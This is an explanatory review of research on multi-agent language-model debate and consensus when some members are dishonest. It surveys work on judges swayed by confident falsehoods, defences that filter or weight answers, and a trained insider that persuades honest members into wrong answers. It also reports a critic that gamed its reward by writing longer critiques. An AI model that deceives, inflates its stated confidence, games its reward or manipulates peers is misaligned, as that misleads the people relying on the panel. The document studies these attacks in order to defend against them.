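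Khan and colleagues limit the claim in two ways. Without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was correct, and the judge could not tell. Their debaters were also models trained to be honest, and models trained to deceive might lie better.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions they hold. A debater that has read the story will usually believe the correct answer, so the honest debater's advantage may come partly from believing its answer rather than from the answer being true. A sincerely mistaken debater would then share that part of the advantage.

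### A neutral truth against a forceful falsehood

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, reported a much less favourable result. They tested five open models on questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. The models had 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size). The same model played all three parts. One copy explained the correct answer in neutral terms, and another defended a wrong answer forcefully and without admitting doubt. Each wrote once and could not reply to the other. A third copy chose between them and rated its own confidence from 1 to 5.

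One question was to complete the name "Real ...", given that it belongs to a historic Spanish football club that plays in white and black and helped found the national league. The correct answer is Real Union, but the dishonest debater argued for the much more famous Real Madrid.

The persuasion override rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks the falsehood. Agarwal and Khanna add a version that gives more weight to confident verdicts:

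confidence-weighted override rate = (sum of the judge's confidence on the questions where it picked the falsehood) / (sum of its confidence on all questions).

Confidence here is the judge's own rating divided by five, multiplied by the probability that the model assigned to the likelier verdict. A rating of 4 and a probability of 0.92 give a confidence of 0.736.

Suppose a judge gets one of four questions wrong and has a confidence of 0.6 in each correct answer. The plain override rate is 25%. The weighted rate is 33% if the judge's confidence in the wrong answer is 0.9, and 14% if it is 0.3. The weighted rate has to be read alongside the plain one, because a high value can come from many hesitant errors or a few confident ones.

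These judges chose falsehoods over correct answers, often with high confidence. The paper charts how often this happened by model, topic and length, but its text gives no overall percentage. Most models had their lowest weighted error rates when each side wrote 90 to 120 words. With longer answers, Mistral 7B became easier to mislead again. Phi-4 14B, the least affected at those lengths, stayed fairly confident even when it was wrong. Most models did worse on ordinary questions than on those that TruthfulQA classes as adversarial.

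The experiment had no condition in which both sides wrote neutrally, so it cannot distinguish the effect of persuasion from the effect of the judge's ignorance. A small model that already believes a misconception might choose the false answer however it was phrased.

### What explains the opposite results

| | Khan and colleagues | Agarwal and Khanna |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest or only type of judge model | GPT-4-Turbo | Open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters |
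| Evidence | Verified quotations | The debaters' word |
| Turns per debater | Three | One |
| Honest side | Argued to win | Explained neutrally |
| Judge and debaters the same model | In some debates | Always |

The judge's strength explains part of the difference. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo judged more accurately than Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5, however persuasive the debaters were. Using the same model as judge and debaters cannot explain all of it, because GPT-4-Turbo also judged debates between copies of itself, and the honest debater usually won.

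The number of turns probably matters less than whether anybody answers the false claim. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed the rebuttals from debates about code and logic puzzles, and the judges did no worse. A single criticism of the proposed answer gave almost all the benefit. In Agarwal and Khanna's experiment, the honest side never saw the falsehood, so it could not criticise it. It was also told not to persuade, a disadvantage that an honest debater would not normally have.

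The evidence available to the judge probably matters most. Khan and colleagues' judges knew nothing about the story at first and learned about it from the quotations, so their improvement reflects both how much they learned and how well they resisted lies. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage over a single adviser shrinks when the judge can read the passage. Agarwal and Khanna's judges had no evidence they could check, so they had to rely on what they already knew.

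### Judges who defer to confident phrasing

A judge may also prefer an answer because it sounds certain. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) call a judge sycophantic when it echoes polished or confident answers without assessing them. Their debaters disagreed on some questions without being told to lie. The judge was Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model.

When one of two debaters began with the right answer and the other did not, the judge's final answer was wrong 37% to 46% of the time on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 36% to 41% of the time on everyday reasoning questions. These error rates are not far from the 50% of a coin toss, though questions that divide the debaters are harder than average. Across all MMLU Pro questions, two copies of Qwen with a Qwen judge scored 71.1%, compared with 66.5% for one copy alone.

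The judge was wrong more often on MMLU Pro when the debaters were copies of itself (45.8%) than when they were copies of Llama 3.3 70B (36.8%). On the everyday questions, the two rates were almost the same, so the MMLU Pro gap is weak evidence that a shared model makes a judge easier to mislead.

Yao and colleagues then tested eight sets of instructions for the judge, which told it to be anything from fiercely independent to eager to agree. The system's overall performance hardly changed, and they take this as a sign that a debate with a judge resists sycophancy. The instructions may also have changed the judge's manner more than its ability to tell a sound argument from a fluent one. Either way, telling a judge to be independent looks like a poor defence.

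*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests that when the judges themselves debate, those with a dominant tone or more structured prose sway the others. It supports this with selected cases and does not measure the effect of tone separately.

An opposing debater can still protect a weak judge from a persuasive but dishonest adviser. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B judged claims about Covid and the climate. Both became much less accurate when a single adviser argued for the wrong side. Their accuracy was steadier with two debaters, especially Qwen's, but GPT-4o's verdicts depended partly on whether the honest debater spoke first.

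Style sways human judges too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon or extra length. This style moved verdicts towards the side using it by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers kept only debates in which the style had changed the verdict of at least one model judge, so a typical debater would probably gain less from it. An honest debater can use the same techniques, but then the verdict depends on who uses them better.

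### Stronger models in 2026

Experiments with newer models show that the honest debater still has an advantage in some settings, but none supports a general rule. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) has the design closest to that of Khan and colleagues. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments for three rounds, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. The debaters had no hidden text and no tool for verifying quotations. Judges chose a statement before and after the debate.

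| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for humans, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The humans started below 50% accuracy because about half of them held a mistaken general view of the topic. After the debate, they were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Gemma, a small open model, would have been much more accurate if it had ignored the debate.

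Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks. Most of the model judges already knew the relevant facts, so they had little to gain. When the researchers instructed judges to hold a false general view, debate corrected some but not others. Accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. The instructions told judges both to keep to the assigned view and to revise it for good reasons, so some may have been following instructions rather than weighing arguments.

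Letting judges talk to each other did not help when they were all the same model. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some with a false view, heard a debate and then had to reach a consensus. Their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. When the judges did not have to agree, a judge who was alone in having the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who was alone in having the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time.

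Elasky and colleagues obtained better results on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, where the judge could see the whole task and check the proposed answer. One model proposed an answer and a critic agreed or disagreed, with neither assigned to lie. The researchers scored judges on how well they recognised both right and wrong answers. With Claude Opus 4.6 debating and Opus 4.5 judging, the judge scored 15.7 points higher with a critic than with a single adviser. Two other pairs of models also gained, mostly because their judges accepted fewer wrong answers, but two pairs gained nothing.

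In the three pairs that gained, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judges checked far less once they had seen its objection. They tended to summarise the objection as if it were testimony, which is another form of deference. The successful pairs were also the most capable, and five pairs are too few to separate the effects of capability, the critic's advantage and the judge's checking.

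Khan and colleagues selected the most persuasive arguments but did not train their debaters to win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did train theirs, on mathematics problems, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. One copy of a Gemini model wrote a solution, another criticised it, and a weaker Gemini model judged. The critic earned a reward whenever the judge rejected the solution, even a correct one. In early trials without a word limit, the critic learned to write at great length and won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer text. With critiques limited to 150 words or fewer, the judge stayed accurate for much longer than it did without a critic. Khan and colleagues had also capped the length of arguments, so their finding that persuasion favours the truth may depend on such limits.

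## Rules and training meant to withstand corrupted members

Computer scientists studied how groups cope with dishonest members long before anyone combined language models. In 1982, Lamport, Shostak and Pease compared the problem to that of Byzantine generals around an enemy city who must agree on a plan by messenger, though some may be traitors. A member with a Byzantine fault may behave in any way, including lying, sending nonsense, falling silent or telling different members different things. The definition doesn't depend on motive, so it covers a weak model that makes honest mistakes as well as a corrupted member. Some striking results for panels of language models rely on this broad definition.

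### The one-third condition

A group can be sure of reaching agreement only if fewer than a third of its members are faulty. If B of the N members are faulty, the condition is

N ≥ 3B + 1.

A panel of seven can therefore tolerate two faulty members, since 3 × 2 + 1 = 7. Tolerating three would take a panel of ten. Anand and Pappas (2026) apply this result to language models in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*. They note that reaching exact agreement with B faulty members also takes at least B + 1 rounds of messages, which is three rounds for the panel of seven.

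A panel of three shows why the condition is needed. Suppose P tells Q to attack, but R tells Q that P ordered a retreat. P may be faulty and have given two different orders, or R may be faulty and have misreported P's order. Q receives the same messages in both cases, so no rule can identify the faulty member. An honest fourth member would give Q another report of P's order, and Q could then follow the majority.

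The condition fits panels of language models only loosely. It allows for members that send different messages to different recipients, whereas in most debates everybody reads the same text. It also concerns whether members agree, not whether they are right. A panel of seven with two members that always vote wrong meets the condition, but a majority vote is then correct only if at least four of the five honest members are right. If each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the panel is right 74% of the time, less often than a single honest member.

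In theory, fifteen honest members can reach agreement despite seven corrupted ones, but this guarantees only that a suitable procedure exists, not that the members will find it. Anand and Pappas tested whether language models could reach agreement unaided. Fifteen honest copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, had to settle on the same whole number between 0 and 50 while corrupted copies tried to prevent it. With no corrupted copies, the honest ones agreed in 70% to 90% of trials across three settings for how much randomness the models used in generating text. With two, they agreed in 80%, 10% and 0% of trials at those settings, though each figure comes from only ten trials. With six, they never agreed, whether they had ten, twenty or thirty rounds.

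### Discarding extreme values

The oldest remedy is to ignore outliers. Weighted mean-subsequence-reduced filtering (W-MSR), from 2013, belongs to a family of rules that do this for groups that must agree on a number. In the simplest version, each honest member collects everyone's numbers and removes the f lowest and the f highest, where f is the number of faulty members it wants to withstand. It then bases its next proposal on the rest.

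Suppose a panel of seven has five honest members, who propose 18, 20, 21, 22 and 24, and two corrupted members, who propose 0 and 50. With f set to 2, each honest member drops the two lowest numbers, 0 and 18, and the two highest, 24 and 50, and keeps 20, 21 and 22. This discards two honest proposals, but it prevents the corrupted ones from moving the panel outside the honest range. A corrupted number below all the honest ones could survive only if two other corrupted numbers were removed from beneath it, which would require three corrupted members.

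Anand and Pappas applied this filter before passing the numbers to their language models, which chose their own next proposals from those that remained. Agreement rose to about 100%, even with more corrupted members than the one-third condition allows. They attribute this partly to a weak attack, because their corrupted members pushed towards the ends of the range, which the filter removes. An attacker that stayed within the range of the honest members' proposals could get past it.

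A developer rarely knows how many members are corrupted, but the filter may still work if the developer overestimates the number. With the assumed number, f, fixed at 6, the honest members agreed in every trial, whether zero, two or four members were corrupted. Without the filter, they agreed in 60%, 30% and 20% of trials, respectively. The filter made little difference on a network in which each member heard only some of the others, because the honest members there usually agreed without it.

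These rules rely on numbers having an order. Multiple-choice options have no order, since C is not a compromise between B and D, so a debate over them needs another way to identify extreme answers.

### Weighting answers by confidence

A panel could instead give the most weight to the members that are most confident in their answers. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls its version CP-WBFT (confidence probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerance). Each member gives an answer, and the system assigns it a confidence between 0 and 1. Each member then compares its confidence with that of the members whose answers it receives, and adopts the answer of a more confident member if there is one. Finally, the system selects the remaining answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break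 ties.

Under this rule, one member can override the other six. If six members answer 40 with confidence 0.7 and the seventh answers 43 with confidence 0.95, the panel's answer is 43.

The result then depends on where the confidence figure comes from. In one version, the member outputs it directly. In the other, a small classifier uses the model's internal activity while it answers to estimate whether the answer is right. On school mathematics, the best classifiers were correct about 84% to 85% of the time. The classifier version requires access to every member's internal activity, which a developer does not have for most commercial models.

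Relying on stated confidence has a weakness, because a corrupted member can claim to be certain. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with panels of seven in which the corrupted members always reported full confidence. One panel had four copies of GPT-4o mini, two of the weaker GPT-3.5 and one corrupted member. When all members could communicate with each other, the accuracy of the GPT-4o mini members on a hundred competition mathematics problems fell from 81% to 50%. The accuracy of the GPT-3.5 members rose from 23% to 49%, which suggests that the whole panel copied the same answers.

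Stronger models did no better. On thirty everyday reasoning questions, again with one corrupted member, the accuracy of four copies of GPT-5 fell from 85% to 17%. On problems from HMMT, a student mathematics competition, four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol started with every answer right but fell to 10% accuracy when they faced three corrupted members. The rule required these models to defer to the most confident member, so their own ability hardly mattered.

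### Filtering received messages

Lee and colleagues propose self-anchored consensus, or SAC, in which members judge each other's answers themselves and ignore the sender's claims about its own reliability. It works as follows:

1. Each member answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. It sends the answer to the members it is connected to, and scores every answer it receives.
3. It picks out the answers that scored lower than its own and discards up to F of them, starting with the lowest. F is the number of unreliable neighbours it is prepared to face.
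4. It reads the remaining answers with their scores and either revises its own answer or keeps it.

The members then repeat the last three steps for a set number of rounds. Suppose a member scores its own answer 0.8 and the six it receives 0.9, 0.85, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If F is 2, it drops the two lowest-scored answers and reads the other four. The network also needs enough connections that dropping F messages per member never splits the panel into groups cut off from each other.

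In the test with GPT-4o mini, those members' accuracy was 78% with SAC, down from 81% before they exchanged anything. The GPT-5 members went from 83% to 82%, and the GPT-5.6 Sol members from 100% to 93%. SAC therefore prevented nearly all the harm that the confidence rule had allowed, but the strong members gained nothing from the discussion. Small open models did gain on another set of mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 42% to 55% for the weaker honest members and from 68% to 72% for the stronger ones.

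With seven members and six rounds, this protection takes 91 model calls, while a plain vote would take seven. It also relies on members' ability to recognise a good answer. Lee and colleagues point out that an overconfident member may give correct answers low scores, discard them and stay wrong. The corrupted members they tested were not very demanding opponents, since they passed on answers from a weak model and lied about their confidence but did not try to win an argument.

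### Credibility scores learned from past answers

The rules so far treat each question separately. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, keep a record instead. Every member starts with the same credibility score, for example 0.5. After the members answer a question, the system combines their answers and gives more weight to those with higher scores. A separate judge model grades the combined answer with a reward between −1 and 1, and the system estimates how much each member contributed to it. It then updates the scores:

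new score = old score × (1 + learning rate × contribution × reward).

With a learning rate of 0.2 and a combined answer that earns a reward of −1, the score of a member with a contribution of 0.6 falls from 0.5 to 0.44, while that of a member with a contribution of 0.1 falls from the same start to only 0.49. Over many questions, members that keep pushing the panel towards bad answers lose influence, though they never see their scores.

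When members work separately, the system can calculate each member's contribution as a Shapley value, a measure from game theory. It recomputes the reward for every subset of answers, with and without that member's answer, and takes a weighted average of the differences. This soon requires too much computation, and it doesn't work when members influence each other, so in discussions the judge estimates the contributions from the transcript.

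Ebrahimi and colleagues tested panels of five small models, three of them instructed to introduce subtle errors. Adding scores to the system raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 65% to 75.5% for one arrangement of Qwen 2.5 7B and from 23% to about 43% for one of Llama 3.2 3B. Accuracy improved in nearly every setting but fell by 7 points in one.

A plain majority vote still beat the scores on GSM8K, even with a corrupted majority, because the corrupted members sometimes switched to the right answer during the discussion. Ebrahimi and colleagues also suspect that the judge made mistakes when tracing contributions through long calculations, and so rewarded the wrong members. The scores depend on a good judge, and replacing GPT-4o mini with Llama 3.2 3B as judge cut Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K by 54%. But Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that a developer with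 a judge good enough to grade every answer might do better to have it answer the questions itself. Scores based on past answers also offer little protection when a previously honest member first turns dishonest.

### Six malicious members, or one

Two published experiments on these defences measured very different things, and their results seem to contradict each other. Zheng and colleagues report correct outcomes on GSM8K with six of seven members malicious, far beyond the one-third condition. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) reports that a single faulty member is enough to make agreement collapse.

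| | Zheng and colleagues | Berdoz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer ten selected questions in each subject | Agree on a whole number between 0 and 50 |
| Faulty members | Six of seven, all weaker models | One to four, alongside eight honest members |
| Instructions to the faulty members | Solve the problem | Prevent agreement without being noticed |
| Honest members | GPT-4o mini or Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-14B |
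| Success | The answer that the system selects is correct | All honest members hold the same number, which one of them started with, when two thirds of the panel votes to stop |

In the main tests by Zheng and colleagues, the "malicious" members were simply weaker models. The malicious model was GPT-3.5 and the honest one was GPT-4o mini, and under the instructions printed in the paper, both were supposed to be helpful and solve the problem step by step. In a preliminary test without confidence weighting, one honest member and six malicious ones all heard each other, and 63% of their first answers were right. Even if the honest member was always right, the malicious ones must have been right at least 57% of the time. The panel's outcome was correct on nine of the ten questions, which is much less surprising when the malicious members are right that often.

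The version that reads internal activity was tested under harder conditions. The honest member was Llama 3.1 8B, the other six were copies of the older Llama 3 8B, and only one first answer in seven was right. The system still selected the correct answer to all ten GSM8K questions in every network arrangement. In one arrangement, only two of the seven members had the right answer at the end, but a classifier trained to recognise correct answers had picked out the one model that was right at the start. This result is useful, but it rests on ten questions chosen to separate the two models, and none of the six older models was trying to deceive anyone. On safety questions, the version that relies on stated confidence selected the right answer at most 40% of the time.

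Berdoz and colleagues asked honest members to agree on a number, with no correct answer and no reason to prefer one number to another. Panels with only honest members reached a valid agreement in 41.6% of 600 runs, even though the task should have made agreement easy. The rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. Mentioning that corrupted members might exist lowered Qwen3-14B's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Agreement was therefore already fragile before a real attacker joined the eight honest members. Most failures were timeouts after fifty rounds, and panels seldom settled on an invalid number, so the corrupted members were preventing a decision, which is much easier than controlling its outcome.

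Other experiments suggest that the collapse is not universal. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*, had three honest copies of GPT-4o try to meet at the same point on a line within ten rounds. They succeeded in 95% of games without an attacker and in 86% of games with one prompted to keep them apart. Any shared point counted as success, and members did not have to vote to stop. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, used much the same game with Qwen3.5-9B, a mid-sized open model, which succeeded in only 46% of games without an attacker and 32% with a prompted one. Much of the difference between the main results therefore comes from how well the honest models cooperate without an attacker and how strict the test of success is.

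The warning from Berdoz and colleagues therefore applies mainly to panels that must reach consensus. For a panel that selects an answer by vote or confidence, the danger is a wrong decision.

### Who hears whom

A corrupted member's influence also depends on its place in the group. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared six existing systems, each with one of three structures. In a linear system, each member passes its work to the next, as when a programmer hands code to a tester. In a flat system, all members talk to each other. In a hierarchical system, such as a debate with a judge, a member at the top receives work from several others, who may also talk among themselves.

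Huang and colleagues made one member faulty at a time, either by rewriting its instructions or by inserting errors into its messages, without telling the other members. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on programming, mathematics, translation and grading other models' answers. On average, hierarchical systems lost 5.5% of their performance, flat ones 10.5% and linear ones 23.7%. The order was the same for both models and both ways of making a member faulty. Huang and colleagues attribute it to the member at the top of a hierarchy, which receives several attempts at the same task and can detect when one is wrong. In a linear system, later members may receive only the faulty version.

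Only two systems represented each structure, and they also differed in size and in the faulty member's job. One of the linear systems and one of the flat ones were built only for programming, where faults reduced performance most, by 22.6% compared with 4.7% for translation. The gap between structures may therefore be smaller than it looks. The study also tested telling every member to challenge what it receives and adding an inspector to correct messages. Together, these two repairs recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance in the two systems that needed them most.

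Position also mattered in other experiments. Zheng and colleagues tested a star-shaped network, in which all messages pass through one central member. The outcome was right on 90% of the safety questions with the strong model at the centre, and on 10% with a weak one there. In the number game run by Ju and colleagues, the attacker did the most damage when it could address every honest member, and none when it could reach only one member at the end of a chain. The top of a hierarchy is safe only while the member there is honest, and Huang and colleagues did not test a faulty member in that position.

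### An insider that learned from transcripts

The corrupted members described so far followed instructions, inserted errors or repeated weak answers, but none had learned how its audience responds. Ju and colleagues trained an insider to learn this from transcripts of the panel's past debates. It also had the honest members' instructions, but it had no access to their inner workings and could influence them only by taking part in the debate.

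Three honest copies of Qwen3.5-9B debated with this insider for three rounds, following the procedure of Du and colleagues. The insider was built on Qwen3-4B, an older and smaller model. The researchers ran 400 MMLU-Pro questions three times, and the insider defended an assigned wrong option on each question. Only the honest members' final answers counted, so any damage had to come from persuasion.

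The honest members' answers were right 68.9% of the time without an attack and 25.4% of the time with the insider. The majority vote of the three honest members fell from 69.1% to 25.6%. One insider among four members is the most that the classical one-third condition allows, so a panel can meet that condition and still lose most of its correct answers.

Training made the attack much stronger. Ju and colleagues also recreated the attacks by Amayuelas and Kraidia, which used no trained persuader and left the honest members' accuracy at 57.8% and 56.4%. Earlier trained persuaders had been trained to change a single listener's mind. The one in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) lowered accuracy to 53.5%, and one that Bozdag and colleagues published in 2026 lowered it to 42.8%. The comparison with Bozdag's persuader is not quite even, because it used a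 smaller base model and was trained on different material. When tested on that material, the two attacks were about equally effective.

The next table gives the accuracy of the honest members under each defence.

| Defence | No attack | With the trained insider |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 25.4% |
| Confidence weighting (CP-WBFT) | 67.9% | 32.3% |
| Filtering received messages (SAC) | 68.3% | 36.8% |
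| Discarding extremes (W-MSR) | 68.4% | 46.1% |
| Training honest members to hold firm | 71.3% | 68.8% |

Discarding extremes recovered a little under half of the loss, and the other two rules recovered much less. SAC had done far better in the tests by Lee and colleagues, where it kept strong members close to their original accuracy. The difference is most likely due to the attacker. SAC asks each member to score the messages it receives, so a message that persuades a member will probably also get a high score from that member, and the filter will fail along with the debate. A weak model's answer with no real argument behind it is much easier to score correctly.

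Results in the number game were similar. The trained insider lowered the rate of agreement from 46% to 14%. Discarding extremes raised it to 23%, while the other two rules left it at 14%. SAC also reduced agreement to 25% when nobody was attacking.

### Training honest members to hold firm

Of the defences that Ju and colleagues tried, only training the honest members came close to undoing the attack. The researchers collected debates that included an attacker and generated several possible replies for an honest member at each point. They labelled a reply consistent if it matched the answer that the same member had given to the same question in a debate without an attacker, and swayed if it did not. They then trained the model to prefer consistent replies.

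The trained members scored 68.8% against the insider, almost the same as untrained members had scored with no attack. They had trained against an earlier, weaker version of the insider. They also scored 68.1% against the persuader by Bozdag and colleagues, up from 42.8% before training. Their training had not included that persuader, so they had apparently learned something more general than how to recognise one attacker.

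The trained members faced only one insider at a time, and several working together might overcome their resistance. The researchers also did not retrain the insider against any of the defences. This matters most for the strongest result, because an attacker that could study transcripts of the trained members might find new ways to persuade them. In computer security, a defence tested only against attackers unaware of it has passed an easy test. All the honest members were copies of one model, so the experiment did not test panels that mix model families.

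The insider lowered accuracy about as much on four question sets it had not trained on, and rewording the honest members' instructions made little difference. But in the number game it was the most effective attacker against only four of six other models, and it failed against Gemma 3 12B. A developer also has to be able to retrain the members of its panel, which may be impossible when they belong to other companies.

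### Whether firm members still accept corrections

A debate member that never changes its answer cannot be misled, but it cannot be corrected either. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) measured both effects of persuasion on MMLU-Pro. GPT-4o initially answered 55.9% of the questions correctly. After three turns of misleading persuasion, it had abandoned 51% of its correct answers, and its accuracy had fallen to 27.3%. When the persuasion instead favoured the right answer, GPT-4o corrected 85% of its mistakes within three turns, and its accuracy rose to 93.5%.

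These figures allow a rough calculation. A version of GPT-4o that ignored all persuasion would stay at 55.9%. If a share q of the challenges it meets is misleading and the rest are valid, the real GPT-4o ends up with an average accuracy of

27.3q + 93.5(1 − q).

This falls below 55.9 only when q exceeds about 0.57. By this measure, ignoring everyone is better only if most challenges are misleading. The calculation overstates the value of open-mindedness, because the helpful persuader always argued for the right answer, and honest members of a real panel are often wrong. It still shows that training models to hold firm could do more harm than good in a panel where attacks are rare.

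The training by Ju and colleagues does not reward correctness directly. If a member was wrong in the debate without an attacker, the reply that repeats the mistake is labelled as the better one. But honest members could correct each other in those debates, so the answer the training preserves may have come from a valid correction.

When nobody was attacking, the trained members were slightly more accurate than the untrained ones (71.3% against 68.9%), so the training evidently did not ruin the debate. But this does not prove that members still accept good advice. If they kept more of their correct answers, that gain could hide a reluctance to give up wrong ones. A clearer test would be to show a sound argument from an honest peer only to members that start with a wrong answer, and compare how often they change their answer before and after the training.

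*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) trained models on examples of both rejecting misleading arguments and accepting valid ones, and reports that the resulting models resisted misinformation and still took corrections. The training used trivia questions, where the model often either knows the fact or does not. In a debate over a hard exam question, a member has to judge an argument it could not have produced itself, and this is when a skilled insider can most easily mislead it.

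## Mixing model families in a debate with a corrupted member

A developer that cannot retrain its panel's members can still choose which models to include. In most of the attacks described so far, the honest members were copies of one model, so they had the same gaps in knowledge. A member from another family might notice an error that the copies would accept, but it might also be the corrupted member.

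### Why similar models converge

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, give a theoretical reason for mixing. In their model of debate, a member's answer depends on its interpretation of the question, which they call a concept. After reading its peers' answers, the member reweights each interpretation by how well it explains them:

new weight = initial weight × P(answer 1 | interpretation) × ... × P(answer n | interpretation).

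Suppose a member initially favours the right interpretation by 60 to 40, and an answer based on a misconception is twice as likely under the wrong interpretation as under the right one. Reading one such answer lowers the member's confidence in the right interpretation to 43%, and reading three lowers it to 16%. This update treats the three answers as separate evidence, even if they come from copies of one model making the same mistake. An equally informative correct answer from a different model would then raise the confidence to 27%.

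Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of identical members grows, the chance that a round of debate changes their most likely interpretation approaches zero. They also prove that the members' expected accuracy after the debate falls as more of them share a misconception. In an experiment, they showed a model eleven answers and varied how many of them matched one randomly chosen answer. The model was more likely to repeat that answer the more often it appeared.

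Mixing families is not guaranteed to help. Estornell and Liu expect models with overlapping training data to share many misconceptions, so adding more models may not remove them. They also ran ordinary debates, with no attacker, among six members split evenly between two families. The mixed panel scored lower than six copies of the better model in all twelve comparisons, though some of the gaps were within the margin of error. On arithmetic, six copies of GPT-3.5 scored 88%, while three copies of GPT-3.5 with three of Mistral 7B scored 56%.

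Mixed panels also converge when they debate. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) compared debate with voting in a panel of five models, each from a different family, on tasks that required original ideas. Debate produced better ideas on average, but the ideas varied less from one run to the next.

### One outsider among three members

Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, tested mixed panels under attack. Each panel had three members and followed Du and colleagues' procedure, with four rounds of revision. A uniform panel had three honest copies of one model. To make a mixed panel, the researchers replaced one copy with an outsider from another model family, which was honest in one version and corrupted in the other. They gave the corrupted outsider a plausible wrong answer to each problem and told it to defend that answer.

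The study uses two measures:

harmful-revision rate = (honest members' changes of answer that end in a wrong answer) / (all honest members' changes of answer)

flip rate = (questions on which at least one honest member ends up wrong) / (questions that all honest members first answered correctly), where the numerator counts only questions that are also in the denominator.

The harmful-revision rate covers only the first exchange, while the flip rate covers the whole debate. A revision counts as harmful even if the member swaps one wrong answer for another.

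The main test used 262 hard competition mathematics problems from MATH-500 and ran each three times. The honest members were copies of Llama 3.1 70B, a large open model from Meta, and the outsider was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. A second test replaced Llama with GPT-4.1. A third used school mathematics and much smaller models, with copies of Llama 1B as the honest members and Gemma 2B as the outsider. The table leaves out the outsider's own answers.

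| Honest members | Measure | Uniform panel | Honest outsider | Corrupted outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harmful-revision rate | 89.1% | 35.2% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Final accuracy | 41.8% | 71.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | Harmful-revision rate | 73.6% | 58.8% | 75.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | Final accuracy | 74.8% | 81.4% | 74.5% |
| Llama 1B | Harmful-revision rate | 84.0% | 74.9% | 86.8% |
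| Llama 1B | Final accuracy | 40.1% | 43.7% | 33.2% |

The honest outsider helped in all three tests, by far the most with Llama 70B. In the first exchange, the copies of Llama changed their answers 12% of the time in the uniform panel and 42% of the time with the honest outsider. Corrections rose from 1.3% to 27.3% of all first-exchange responses, while harmful revisions rose only from 11.0% to 14.8%.

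The panel with the corrupted outsider had almost the same harmful-revision rate as the uniform panel, but its final accuracy was 20 points lower. The rate understates the damage because it doesn't account for how often members change their answers. Harmful revisions made up 39.8% of responses with the corrupted outsider, compared with 11.0% in the uniform panel. The accuracy figures imply that roughly a third of the harmful revisions in each panel changed a correct answer to a wrong one, and the rest replaced one wrong answer with another.

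The GPT-4.1 experiment is a weak test of mixing families, because OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b. Nilayam and colleagues count them as separate families, but they may share more training than models from different companies do.

### Panels that already contain a corrupted member

The researchers also started with panels in which one of the three copies was corrupted and replaced one of the two honest copies with an honest gpt-oss-120b. They repeated the GPT-4.1 version of the experiment on SciBench, a set of science problems. The table shows the flip rates.

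| Honest members and problems | No corrupted member | One copy corrupted | One copy corrupted, one honest outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, science | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

The flip rate was lower in all three tests when the panel included an honest member from another model family. In the two mathematics tests, it was even lower than in panels with no corrupted member. Nilayam and colleagues conclude that such a member can defend a panel that an attacker has already entered.

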